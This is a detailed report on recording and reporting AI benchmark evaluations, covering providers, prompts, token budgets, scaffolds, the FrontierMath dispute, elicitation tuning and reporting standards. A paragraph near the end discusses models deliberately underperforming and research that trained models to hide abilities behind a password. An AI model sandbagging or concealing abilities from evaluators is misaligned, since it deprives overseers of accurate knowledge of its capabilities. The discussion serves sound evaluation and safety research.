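
Many companies host the same open models, and some do it better than others. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The best and worst differed by 4.8 points on a combined quality score and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. Part of that 9.5-point difference is luck. If all 19 services were equally good, the best and worst would still be 3.7 standard errors apart on average, so a standard error of 2.6 points would be enough to produce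 the whole difference.

The faults that Epoch AI found when it tested providers are harder to attribute to chance. Some services returned empty or truncated answers, and some had lower output limits than they advertised. One never received the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch sent through an intermediary, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Providers also ran a newly released model noticeably worse than an established one, which is a problem because evaluators usually want to test new models quickly.

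The interface can affect scores as much as the provider does. Epoch cites a figure from the developer MiniMax, whose model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service test, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one most companies support.

The record should therefore name the provider, any intermediary, the interface, and the numerical precision if the provider discloses it. A quick check is to run some public items first and compare the score with the one the developer published. Epoch AI did this before sending FrontierMath problems to DeepSeek-V3.2 through the hosting company Fireworks, which it had chosen for data security. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the scores on public benchmarks matched, but Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch scored the model on 100 randomly chosen problems instead of the full set.

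### Prompts and sampling settings

The record should include the complete prompt, any system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) and any worked examples. Writing "the standard prompt" is not specific enough. Epoch AI looked at four software packages that run GPQA-Diamond and found four different prompt wordings and default temperatures from 0 to 1.

Early language models could be extremely sensitive to how a prompt was written. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest spread on any task was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4.

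Newer results are mixed. Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond and got scores from 74% to 80%, but saw about as much variation when it repeated the same settings. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that leading models are still sensitive to prompts in much the same way as small open ones. *CombEval* (2026) tested models on counting problems in two equivalent wordings. Average accuracy was about the same for both, but the weaker models often solved a problem in only one wording, while the newest models were more consistent. Some of that inconsistency would appear even with identical wording, because a model's answers vary between runs. Wording is probably a minor source of error for a current model on a simple test, but it is easy to record.

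Sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum length of a reply, and any rule that limits the model to choosing from the most likely words. If the provider doesn't let users change a setting, the report can list it as "provider default".

### Reasoning effort and token budget

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. On ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles, o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, while the smaller o4-mini went from 21% to 42%. Labels such as "high" mean different amounts of work in different models, so the record should also give the average number of tokens used. (Tokens are the pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.)

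A token budget limits how much an agent can read and write before the evaluator stops it. AISI and the security company Irregular set budgets far above the usual level for their private hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, reports that for about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

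Larger token budgets help in some other fields too. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on two programming benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

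The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI defines a model's time horizon on hacking tasks as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

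Evaluators should therefore record both the token budget and the share of runs that reached it. If many runs did, the score may be well below what the agent could achieve with a larger budget. If the logs show how many tokens each successful run used, evaluators can also estimate the score for a smaller budget. This estimate is less reliable if the prompt included the limit, as Epoch's FrontierMath prompt does, because the agent may have planned around it. Evaluators should also record whether the prompt included the limit.

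### Scaffold, tools and machines

Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The researchers published their predictions before running the tests. They correctly predicted gaps of at least 10 points between scaffolds, and the largest was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. They also expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions the strongest Claude model gained the most from a more elaborate scaffold. GPT-5.5 and Gemini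 3.1 Pro did not get the same benefit, so no single scaffold is fair to every model.

Small comparisons can exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 tau-bench tasks by 27 points (four tasks), but repeating one run with nothing changed also moved the score by 13 points.

How much the scaffold affects the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues estimated how similarly different scaffolds rank models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, though the estimate for Online-Mind2Web is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58. In other cases the scaffold mainly affects how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three scaffolds, and Kimi K3 used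 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

The entry for the scaffold should give its name and exact version, the tools it provides, when it retries or stops, and what it does when a task's history gets too long for the model to read. A separate entry should record whether the agent had internet access and which sites, if any, were blocked, since agents can look up answers online.

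The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same Claude model with the same scaffold scored 6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when its tasks had no limits on memory and processing power than when Anthropic strictly enforced the benchmark's specifications. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the agent use memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

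Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which the system shuts the task down. It also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups match. This rule is reasonable for agent benchmarks, though the 3-point threshold comes mainly from tests of Anthropic's own models.

### Attempts, failed runs, benchmark and grader

The record should give the number of attempts per item, the rule for combining them, any limits on time or cost, and how unfinished runs were counted. When ARC Prize tested o3 at high reasoning effort, the model returned answers for only 37 of 100 tasks, and 82% of those answers were right. Counting the missing tasks as failures would lower the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left both figures off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be easier.

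Smaller numbers of failures can matter too. Epoch AI marked 10 of 290 FrontierMath problems as wrong for Gemini 3 Pro after at least ten failed retries each. Solving those problems could have raised the model's 38% score by up to 3.4 points.

The record should give the benchmark's version and list any items left out. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini scored 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, using only the 477 of 500 tasks that the company had validated on its own systems. Depending on the 23 omitted tasks, the score on all 500 could have been anywhere from 47% to 51%. If a model grades the answers, or plays the customer in a test such as tau-bench, the record should also include that model's version and instructions.

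### The FrontierMath dispute

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its unreleased o3 model and reported that the model solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini and claimed that the model solved over 32% of the problems on its first attempt, using high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code. OpenAI called this figure provisional, and its chart showed results without tools instead.

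Epoch, which had built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, got 11% for o3-mini. In April, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch tested that too and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). If OpenAI used the earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch used the later set of 290, the gap between their scores is about five standard errors for o3-mini and four for o3, which is far too large to be due to chance.

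Epoch AI named three possible causes. OpenAI may have used a stronger internal scaffold, allowed more computation while the model worked, or tested on a different set of problems.

The different problems can't fully explain o3-mini's result, at least if all 180 early problems stayed in the benchmark. A score of 32% on those means about 58 correct answers. Epoch later made 10 problems public and left them out of its test, so even if o3-mini had solved all 10 and none of the newer problems, it would still have had about 48 correct answers out of 290, or 17%.

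The scaffold is a plausible cause. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with an open-source scaffold called Agentless and 61% with an internal one. A difference of that size would account for the whole gap on FrontierMath, though a scaffold that helps with programming may not help as much with mathematics.

More computation is also a plausible explanation. In December, o3 had scored 75.7% in ARC Prize's test within the normal cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Epoch's limit may have been too tight for some models. In November 2025, Epoch raised the FrontierMath token budget tenfold, to 1 million tokens, because models were increasingly running out.

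Another cause of the gap for o3 is that the released model was not the one OpenAI had demonstrated in December. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, saying that the released model was tuned for chat and other products and that customers would get less computation than the December version had used. The released o3 scored 41% and 53% on the ARC puzzles at low and medium effort, well below the December scores. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general, as Candid.Technology reported. A change of model doesn't explain the gap for o3-mini nearly as well, since OpenAI published that score on the day it released the model.

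The following fields would have settled most of the dispute:

- the exact checkpoint
- the identifiers of the problems, with a result for each
- the scaffold and its tools
- the token budget, and the tokens used on each problem
- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

With the problem identifiers and results, Epoch could have compared the results on the problems both sides had run. If they still differed, it could have repeated its test with OpenAI's budget and examined any remaining difference. Publishing the identifiers and results would not have revealed any of the secret problems.

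The evidence so far explains why the released o3 did worse than the demonstration, but not how much each change contributed. The gap for o3-mini remains unexplained, though the most likely causes are the scaffold and the amount of computation. Both organisations also used the original version of the test, which had many faulty problems. Epoch AI now adjusts old scores on the main set as if the maximum had been 57%.

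### A filled-in record

The record below is for an invented model, Heron 2.1, on an invented benchmark of faults in accounting software.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 61.0%, averaged over three trials per task (95% interval 55.7% to 66.3%) |
| Test dates | 3 to 6 November 2026 |
| Model | `heron-2.1-2026-09-14`, the released version |
| Further training | None by the evaluator |
| Safeguards | On, as for customers; 4 refusals in 720 runs |
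| Provider and interface | The developer's own interface, with no intermediary |
| Numerical precision | Unknown; the developer doesn't disclose it |
| System prompt and examples | Full text in `prompts/v3.txt`; no worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0 (provider default); at most 32,000 tokens per reply |
| Reasoning effort | High; average of 1.1 million tokens per run |
| Token budget | 5 million per run, stated in the prompt; 58 runs reached it and failed |
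| Scaffold | `fixloop` 0.9.2, commit `a41c7e2`; summarizes earlier steps when the history gets too long |
| Tools | Command line, file editor |
| Internet access | Off |
| Attempts | Three independent runs per task, all counted |
| Time and cost limits | 2 hours and $15 per run; no run reached either |
| Machine | 4 processor cores; 8 GB of memory guaranteed, shutdown at 24 GB |
| Benchmark | LedgerFix 1.2, all 240 tasks |
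| Grader | The benchmark's own tests, version 1.2.1 |
| Failed runs | 9 server errors after three retries each, scored as failures; leaving them out gives 61.7% |
| Code and logs | Evaluation code at commit `7d90b1f`; full logs of all 720 runs |

Entries such as "unknown" are better than blanks, because a blank might mean that nobody checked. Readers can also use the number of runs that reached the token limit to estimate how much the budget might have mattered. If all 58 of those runs had succeeded with more tokens, the score would have been 69%.

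### Logs, code and withdrawn models

An evaluator should keep every prompt, every output, and every action the agent took with its result. NAAIMES also recommends keeping the logs of any model that graded the answers, and labelling each run as debugging, development or final test. The evaluator should store the logs with the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the evaluation software. Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for every question and links each evaluation to the code that ran it.

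Complete logs let evaluators fix some mistakes without rerunning the models. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two of its hardest FrontierMath problems. In one case the grader was wrong, so Epoch regraded the stored answers and gave credit to five model configurations. In the other, the problem was wrong, so the stored answers were useless and Epoch had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10% on the set.

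Logs also contain information that is lost in an average. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* traced 13 failures to two scaffolds that gave the agent a different version of a program from the one the grader used. Researchers at Princeton University used transcripts of tau-bench runs to check whether agents had followed the rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which the overall score doesn't show. A company that wants to use such an agent would presumably care more about that than about a few points of accuracy.

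Any change to the evaluation should get a new version number. NAAIMES suggests three-part numbers, in which the first part changes for a major redesign, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. Epoch moved to version 1.1.0 when it raised the token budget tenfold, but it reran only some of the recent, high-performing models. Anyone comparing those models with older ones on Epoch's site therefore has to check which version each score came from.

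Once a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run it on new items, give it more trials or a larger budget, or find out whether a different prompt would have helped. Extra trials and any reserve items are therefore worth running before the withdrawal date. Afterward, evaluators can still regrade the stored answers, recalculate the error bars and compare the old model with new ones on the same items. With an open model, the evaluator can keep a copy of the model and the software that runs it. The December 2024 version of o3 is the extreme case. OpenAI tested it on FrontierMath but released a different model to the public, so outsiders could never repeat the test.

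### Papers that test old or weakly configured models

Missing details do more damage when a paper's conclusion is about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. To measure how far behind the tested models were, it used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

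In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time of the test, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the model papers relied on most often was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

The headline gap of 10.45 points depends heavily on an assumption about dates, because only 18.4% of the papers with a readable full text said when the test took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication. If they assume no delay, the median gap is 14.8 points, and if they assume a year, it is 3.8. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model on the scale, the median gap was 3.5. Those papers may be more careful than average, so the gap across the whole literature could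 well be higher. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that researchers tend to test outdated models is strong.

Only 1.2% of papers reported every setting that applied to their model, though that share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026. Of 524 full texts about models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether that mode was on.

Even so, an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models as a class. A doctor who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" can't tell that the researchers tested one cheap model without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, so they don't know how many conclusions a better model would overturn. They also relied on a language model to read the papers, though they checked a sample by hand and corrected the 52.5% estimate for the model's errors.

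Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers that conclude AI performs badly with papers that conclude it performs well, and found no clear difference in how strong the tested models were. Papers with positive conclusions also tend to test outdated models, so they may understate what current systems can do.

The proposed minimum is about two sentences in the methods section, giving the exact model version, the scope of the claim, and whether reasoning was on. The abstract should be just as specific. For example, the claim "GPT-4o mini, without tools, missed 40% of the diagnoses" will still be true when better models come out.

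## Tuning prompts and scaffolding, and reporting the tuning

Even with a complete record of the set-up, a reader can't tell how the model would have scored in a better set-up. Default settings often lower a model's score for trivial reasons. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in several scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. One scaffold, OpenHands, ends a run when the agent keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them the model Kimi K3 had kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one of these runs, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

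Tuning can also inflate a score, because picking the best of many prompts favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of several model variants does. With 20 equally good prompts and 200 items, the winner could easily look about 4 points better than it is. Sometimes the scaffold contains test material. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that one of tau-bench's official agents loads worked examples that overlap with the test tasks.

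### Three aims

How much to tune depends on what the score is for.

| Aim | Prompt, scaffold and safeguards | Amount of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Typical performance for users | Those that users will have | As much as an ordinary user or customer would do |
| Fair comparison of models | The same for every model, or tuned with the same effort for each | Equal |
| The most a capable user could obtain | The best the evaluator can find for this model, with safeguards off if that user could get round them | As much as that user could afford |

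NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade all models the same way whatever the aim, but allows prompts and settings to differ between models when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Some tuning also makes sense when measuring typical performance. A company that sells a customer-service assistant will have tuned its prompt, so a test with a careless prompt would understate the performance its customers get.

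For the third aim, the evaluator has to decide who the capable user is. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes malicious users by technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can pay for. A lone novice might try a few prompts, while a well-funded group could retrain an open model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 75% for matching its elicitation to such users, and called for more detail about the resources it assumed they would have.

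### Keeping the tuning away from the final score

NAAIMES says that tuning on the items used for the final score is one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Its guidance, which draws on AISI's protocol, divides the items into three sets with no overlap. Together, the two documents suggest this procedure:

1. Choose the aim, a baseline set-up and the planned analysis, and run a small pilot.
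2. Set aside 2 to 5 items as an exploratory set, 70% to 80% as a tuning set and 20% to 30% as an evaluation set. Random assignment is safest, with related items kept together.
3. Read the model's answers to the exploratory items and fix obvious faults, such as instructions that the software cuts off.
4. Tune on the tuning set. Log each change, the reason for it and its effect, including changes that didn't help.
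5. Fix the set-up, run it once on the evaluation set and report that score. "Once" means with one set-up, which can still include several trials per item.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 questions on a dangerous subject, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that could score 80%. The evaluator uses 4 questions for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The log might look like this:

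| Run | Change | Reason | Correct, of 146 | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Baseline | 85 (58%) | – |
| 2 | Put the answer on its own line | Grader missed correct answers | 94 (64%) | Yes |
| 3 | Let the model run Python code | Errors in arithmetic | 104 (71%) | Yes |
| 4 | Add three worked examples | Muddled reasoning | 101 (69%) | No |
| 5 | Ask the model to check its work | Careless slips | 108 (74%) | Yes |

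On the evaluation set, the final set-up gets 35 of 50 questions right, or 70%. The 95% interval is 56% to 81%, so the evaluator can't rule out a true score of 80%. A score of 70% on all 200 questions would have given an interval of 63% to 76%.

A footnote in the NAAIMES guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. Here the evaluator would do better to tune on 50 questions and keep 146 for the final score. A score of 70% would then have an interval of about 62% to 77%, which excludes 80%. The smaller tuning set makes it harder to choose between similar prompts, but the biggest early gains often come from fixing faults that are visible in a few answers. The evaluator could also divide the questions into four parts, tune on three and test on the fourth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. This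 gives a test result for every question, but it takes four rounds of tuning, and the average describes the tuning method rather than any one set-up.

In its example guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats a much higher score on the tuning items than on the final set as a possible sign of overfitting. In the example, the gap is 4 points with a standard error of about 7, so a final set of 50 items would reveal only severe overfitting.

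### What post-training enhancements add

A post-training enhancement is any change after a model's main training that raises its performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares these enhancements by their compute-equivalent gain. This is the estimated computation needed to train an unenhanced model to the same score, divided by the computation used to train the enhanced one. For example, a small version of GPT-3 that used a second model to pick its best answer beat a version trained with about 26 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 26.

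| Enhancement | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | About 10% of the original training |
| Prompting | Asking for reasoning "step by step" | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times as much computation per answer |
| Tools | Training a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% of the original training |
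| Scaffold | An agent that explores several solutions and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much computation per answer |
| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times as much computation per answer |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose papers they relied on may have chosen tests on which their own methods did well. The estimated gain also becomes huge on any test where larger models hardly do better. One estimate for a mathematics test exceeded a million, and Davidson and colleagues called some of these figures implausible. AISI says that elicitation can be worth 5 to 20 times the training computation, which is similar to the summary by Davidson and colleagues, but most of their figures were lower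 bounds.

The most important recent enhancement is fine-tuning models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimates the gain at roughly 10 on science and mathematics tests, within a range of 1 to 100. For Claude models, about half the gain came from the training and half from longer reasoning during the test. The estimate is rough because Epoch had to guess which models differed only in their reasoning training. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement.

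The benefit of fine-tuning an agent can also depend on the scaffold. Li and colleagues cite a method that improved one model by 0.6 points in its developer's own scaffold and by 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex.

*Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that better prompts raised average accuracy by 6% over the defaults in Stanford's HELM. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), automatic prompt tuning raised scores on unseen items in seven of nine cases, by up to 26.3 points. On one legal test, the number of correct answers changed by only one, but between 13 and 17 answers (27% to 35% of the test) switched between right and wrong. Some of those switches may be ordinary variation between runs.

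On a test of expert knowledge in 100 fields, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools, over 3 points more than without them, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*. But more tools aren't always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites an agent from the software company Vercel whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when it had 2 tools instead of 15.

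*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B. The researchers then used some tasks to choose a scaffold for each model and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one shared scaffold, this raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points but barely changed average scores. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from avoiding a bad scaffold rather than finding the ideal one for each model.

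METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little benefit from switching to the developers' own products. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better than METR's default scaffolds.

More attempts can't always replace better training. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025), general-purpose models given 256 attempts at each question still did worse than models trained to reason. An outside evaluator who can't fine-tune a model may therefore miss abilities that its developer, or anyone else with a copy of the model, could bring out through fine-tuning.

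### Equal set-ups or best efforts

Some evaluators want every model to have the same prompt and scaffold, so that a higher score can't come from more tuning. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) supports their case. It studied a leaderboard where contributors can choose their own prompts for embedding models, which convert text into numbers for uses such as search. The rankings changed when one model got its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. Developers also know their own models best, so letting each one tune its own model may favour whichever company has the most engineers.

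The argument against a shared set-up is that it always suits some models better than others. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), model rankings with default prompts correlated below 0.5 with rankings after each model's prompt was tuned, although closely matched models can also change places by chance. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two other models on chess puzzles and overtook both after tuning.

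Li and colleagues found a much larger reversal on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 solved (57%) | 31 solved (49%) |
| PI, a minimal scaffold | 19 solved (30%) | 38 solved (60%) |

With one scored run per task, Claude's five-task lead can't be statistically significant, since even the most favourable split would give a p-value of 6%. GPT's 19-task lead is far too large to be due to chance, and so is the 38-point shift between the two scaffolds. An evaluator using only PI would have concluded that GPT was much better, while one using only OpenHands would have found no clear difference.

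A model doesn't always do best with its own developer's scaffold. Codex was not the best scaffold for GPT on any of the three benchmarks, while Claude Code was the best for Claude on two. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found that one model did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics.

Part of this dispute is about whether to rank models or complete products. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably agent benchmarks rank each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. A buyer choosing between products can therefore usually trust such a benchmark's ranking, at least for similar tasks. A researcher who wants to know which model is better needs results from several scaffolds.

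*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* accepts either a single fixed scaffold, with conclusions limited to that scaffold, or a full grid of models and scaffolds. A compromise that takes less compute than the grid is to give each model the same number of tuning attempts on the same tuning items. This isn't perfectly neutral, because the tuning method may suit some models better than others. In the chess study, two of the methods failed to find a better prompt. But if evaluators report both the default and the equally tuned scores, readers can see whether the models' ranking depends on the tuning. If it does, the report shouldn't claim that one model is better in general.

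### What a low score can support

Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation. This matters most when someone uses a low score to argue that a model can't do something dangerous.

| Effort behind the low score | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One attempt with default settings | The product scored this low as an ordinary user would meet it |
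| Tuned prompts, tools and scaffold | People with similar skill and access would probably do no better without fine-tuning |
| The same plus fine-tuning, with refusals removed, by a skilled team | The team knows of no practical way to get a much higher score |

METR's guidelines divide failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as a software bug or a refusal, have an easy fix that works everywhere. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult concept. Trade-offs fall in between, where a fix helps on some tasks and may hurt on others, as when an agent checks every step and runs out of tokens. METR lets evaluators repair spurious failures even in the final test, or count them as successes. This departs from a strict single run, but it is reasonable when the main worry is underestimating a danger. METR based these categories on experience and had not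 tested them by experiment.

If 4 of the 15 wrong answers in the 50-question example were refusals, counting them as correct would raise the score from 70% to 78%, with an interval of 65% to 87%. The evaluator should report both figures, because the model might have got some of those four questions wrong if it had answered.

It is better to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute asks developers for a "helpful only" version, the ability to switch safeguards off, and access to fine-tuning.

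A model might also underperform deliberately, because someone trained it to or for some other reason, and its answers may then look like honest mistakes. Researchers can check whether their elicitation methods would uncover a hidden ability by trying them on models known to have one. For *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to hide abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to bring those abilities out without the password. A team that fails such an exercise has little reason to trust the low scores it measures. Passing is weaker evidence that low scores can be trusted, because an ability that nobody planted may be harder to find.

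Fine-tuning can also fail for more ordinary reasons. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model's best way of doing a task may be one that no human would use, so training it on human examples might not bring out its full ability. The model might also need more examples than the evaluator has.

### Improvements after the test

A model's score can rise after its release as people find better prompts, tools and scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat any measurement of a dangerous ability as a lower bound and recommend a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the model reaches the level that causes concern. They give Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it met the threshold once it had passed half of the tasks.

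In the example with an 80% threshold, an evaluator who expects improvements worth 10 points before the next test should set the trigger at 70% and compare it with the upper end of the interval. Even with 146 final questions, the upper end was 77%, which is above the trigger, so the developer should add the safeguards. One way to choose the margin is to run an older model with today's best scaffold and measure how much its score has risen since its original test.

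When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used a margin based on time, extending the trend in its results six months ahead under aggressive assumptions. It concluded that, if trends held, further development would pose low risk from the threats it considered. It couldn't rule out a sudden breakthrough, and it relied partly on what OpenAI had told it about elicitation and the model's expected abilities.

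The alternative is to retest at fixed intervals, and whenever the developer adds a tool, offers fine-tuning or learns of a better elicitation method. Repeated testing allows a smaller margin for a model that the developer hosts, because they can still restrict it if a new result is worse. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so its margin has to cover any improvements users might make later.

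### Describing the effort

A report should include enough about the tuning for readers to judge whether more work would have raised the score. For the 200-question example, the description might read:

"Two engineers and a subject expert spent 30 hours and $400 on tuning. They tried five set-ups on 146 questions. The score rose from 58% to 74% and was still rising when they stopped. The final set-up scored 70% on 50 unused questions, with 4 refusals. The team could not fine-tune the model or switch off its safeguards, and did not try internet search or several agents working together. The full log is in the appendix."

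A reader can see from this that 70% is a poor estimate of the model's limit, because the team stopped early, left promising methods untried and couldn't remove the refusals. The same 70% would be much better evidence of a limit if the report had described 40 set-ups, with no gain from the last 20.

METR also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they consider the safety margin sufficient. It suggests checking these declarations later by having another team try to beat the score.

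## Writing the report: what to publish, what to withhold and what developers disclose

Since 2025, governments and researchers have issued several sets of advice on what evaluators should publish. They broadly agree on recording the setup and reporting uncertainty, but differ on contamination.

### What the main standards ask for

NIST released the draft of its main guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It had apparently not published a final version by early December. The draft is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, warns that giving a model internet access can contaminate a test, and advises evaluators not to claim more than the benchmark measures. It also suggests publishing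 item-level results along with averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

In its comment on the draft, Princeton University argues that NIST should ask for more than accuracy. The researchers ran 14 models more than 500 times in total and found that accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability barely improved. Average accuracy also counts an answer in the wrong format and a deleted database as equally bad. The researchers want reports to show how much results vary between runs of the same task and how serious the worst failures were. This is good advice for evaluating any agent that will work unsupervised.

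The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) wrote its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The guidance grew out of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, which led to a first list of agreed practices in February, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It covers neither the interpretation of results nor human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with an AI model than with, say, an internet search. NIST's November draft covers uplift and is open for comments until 22 February 2027.

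*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower and more detailed. It is for developers who report tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A reviewer scores a report on 28 criteria, giving one point for each it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria cover uncertainty and the exact model version but not contamination, so a developer could get full marks without disclosing whether the model had trained on the test questions.

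The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets requirements for model evaluations in Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter. NAAIMES notes that evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means that the result should reflect the ability being tested rather than a flaw in the experiment, that it should carry over to real use, and that other people should be able to repeat it. A leaked test would lack internal validity, and omitting the prompt from the report would make the result hard to reproduce.

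*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in a series by members of the network, gives broader advice on what to publish and what to withhold.

| Document | Uncertainty | Contamination | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
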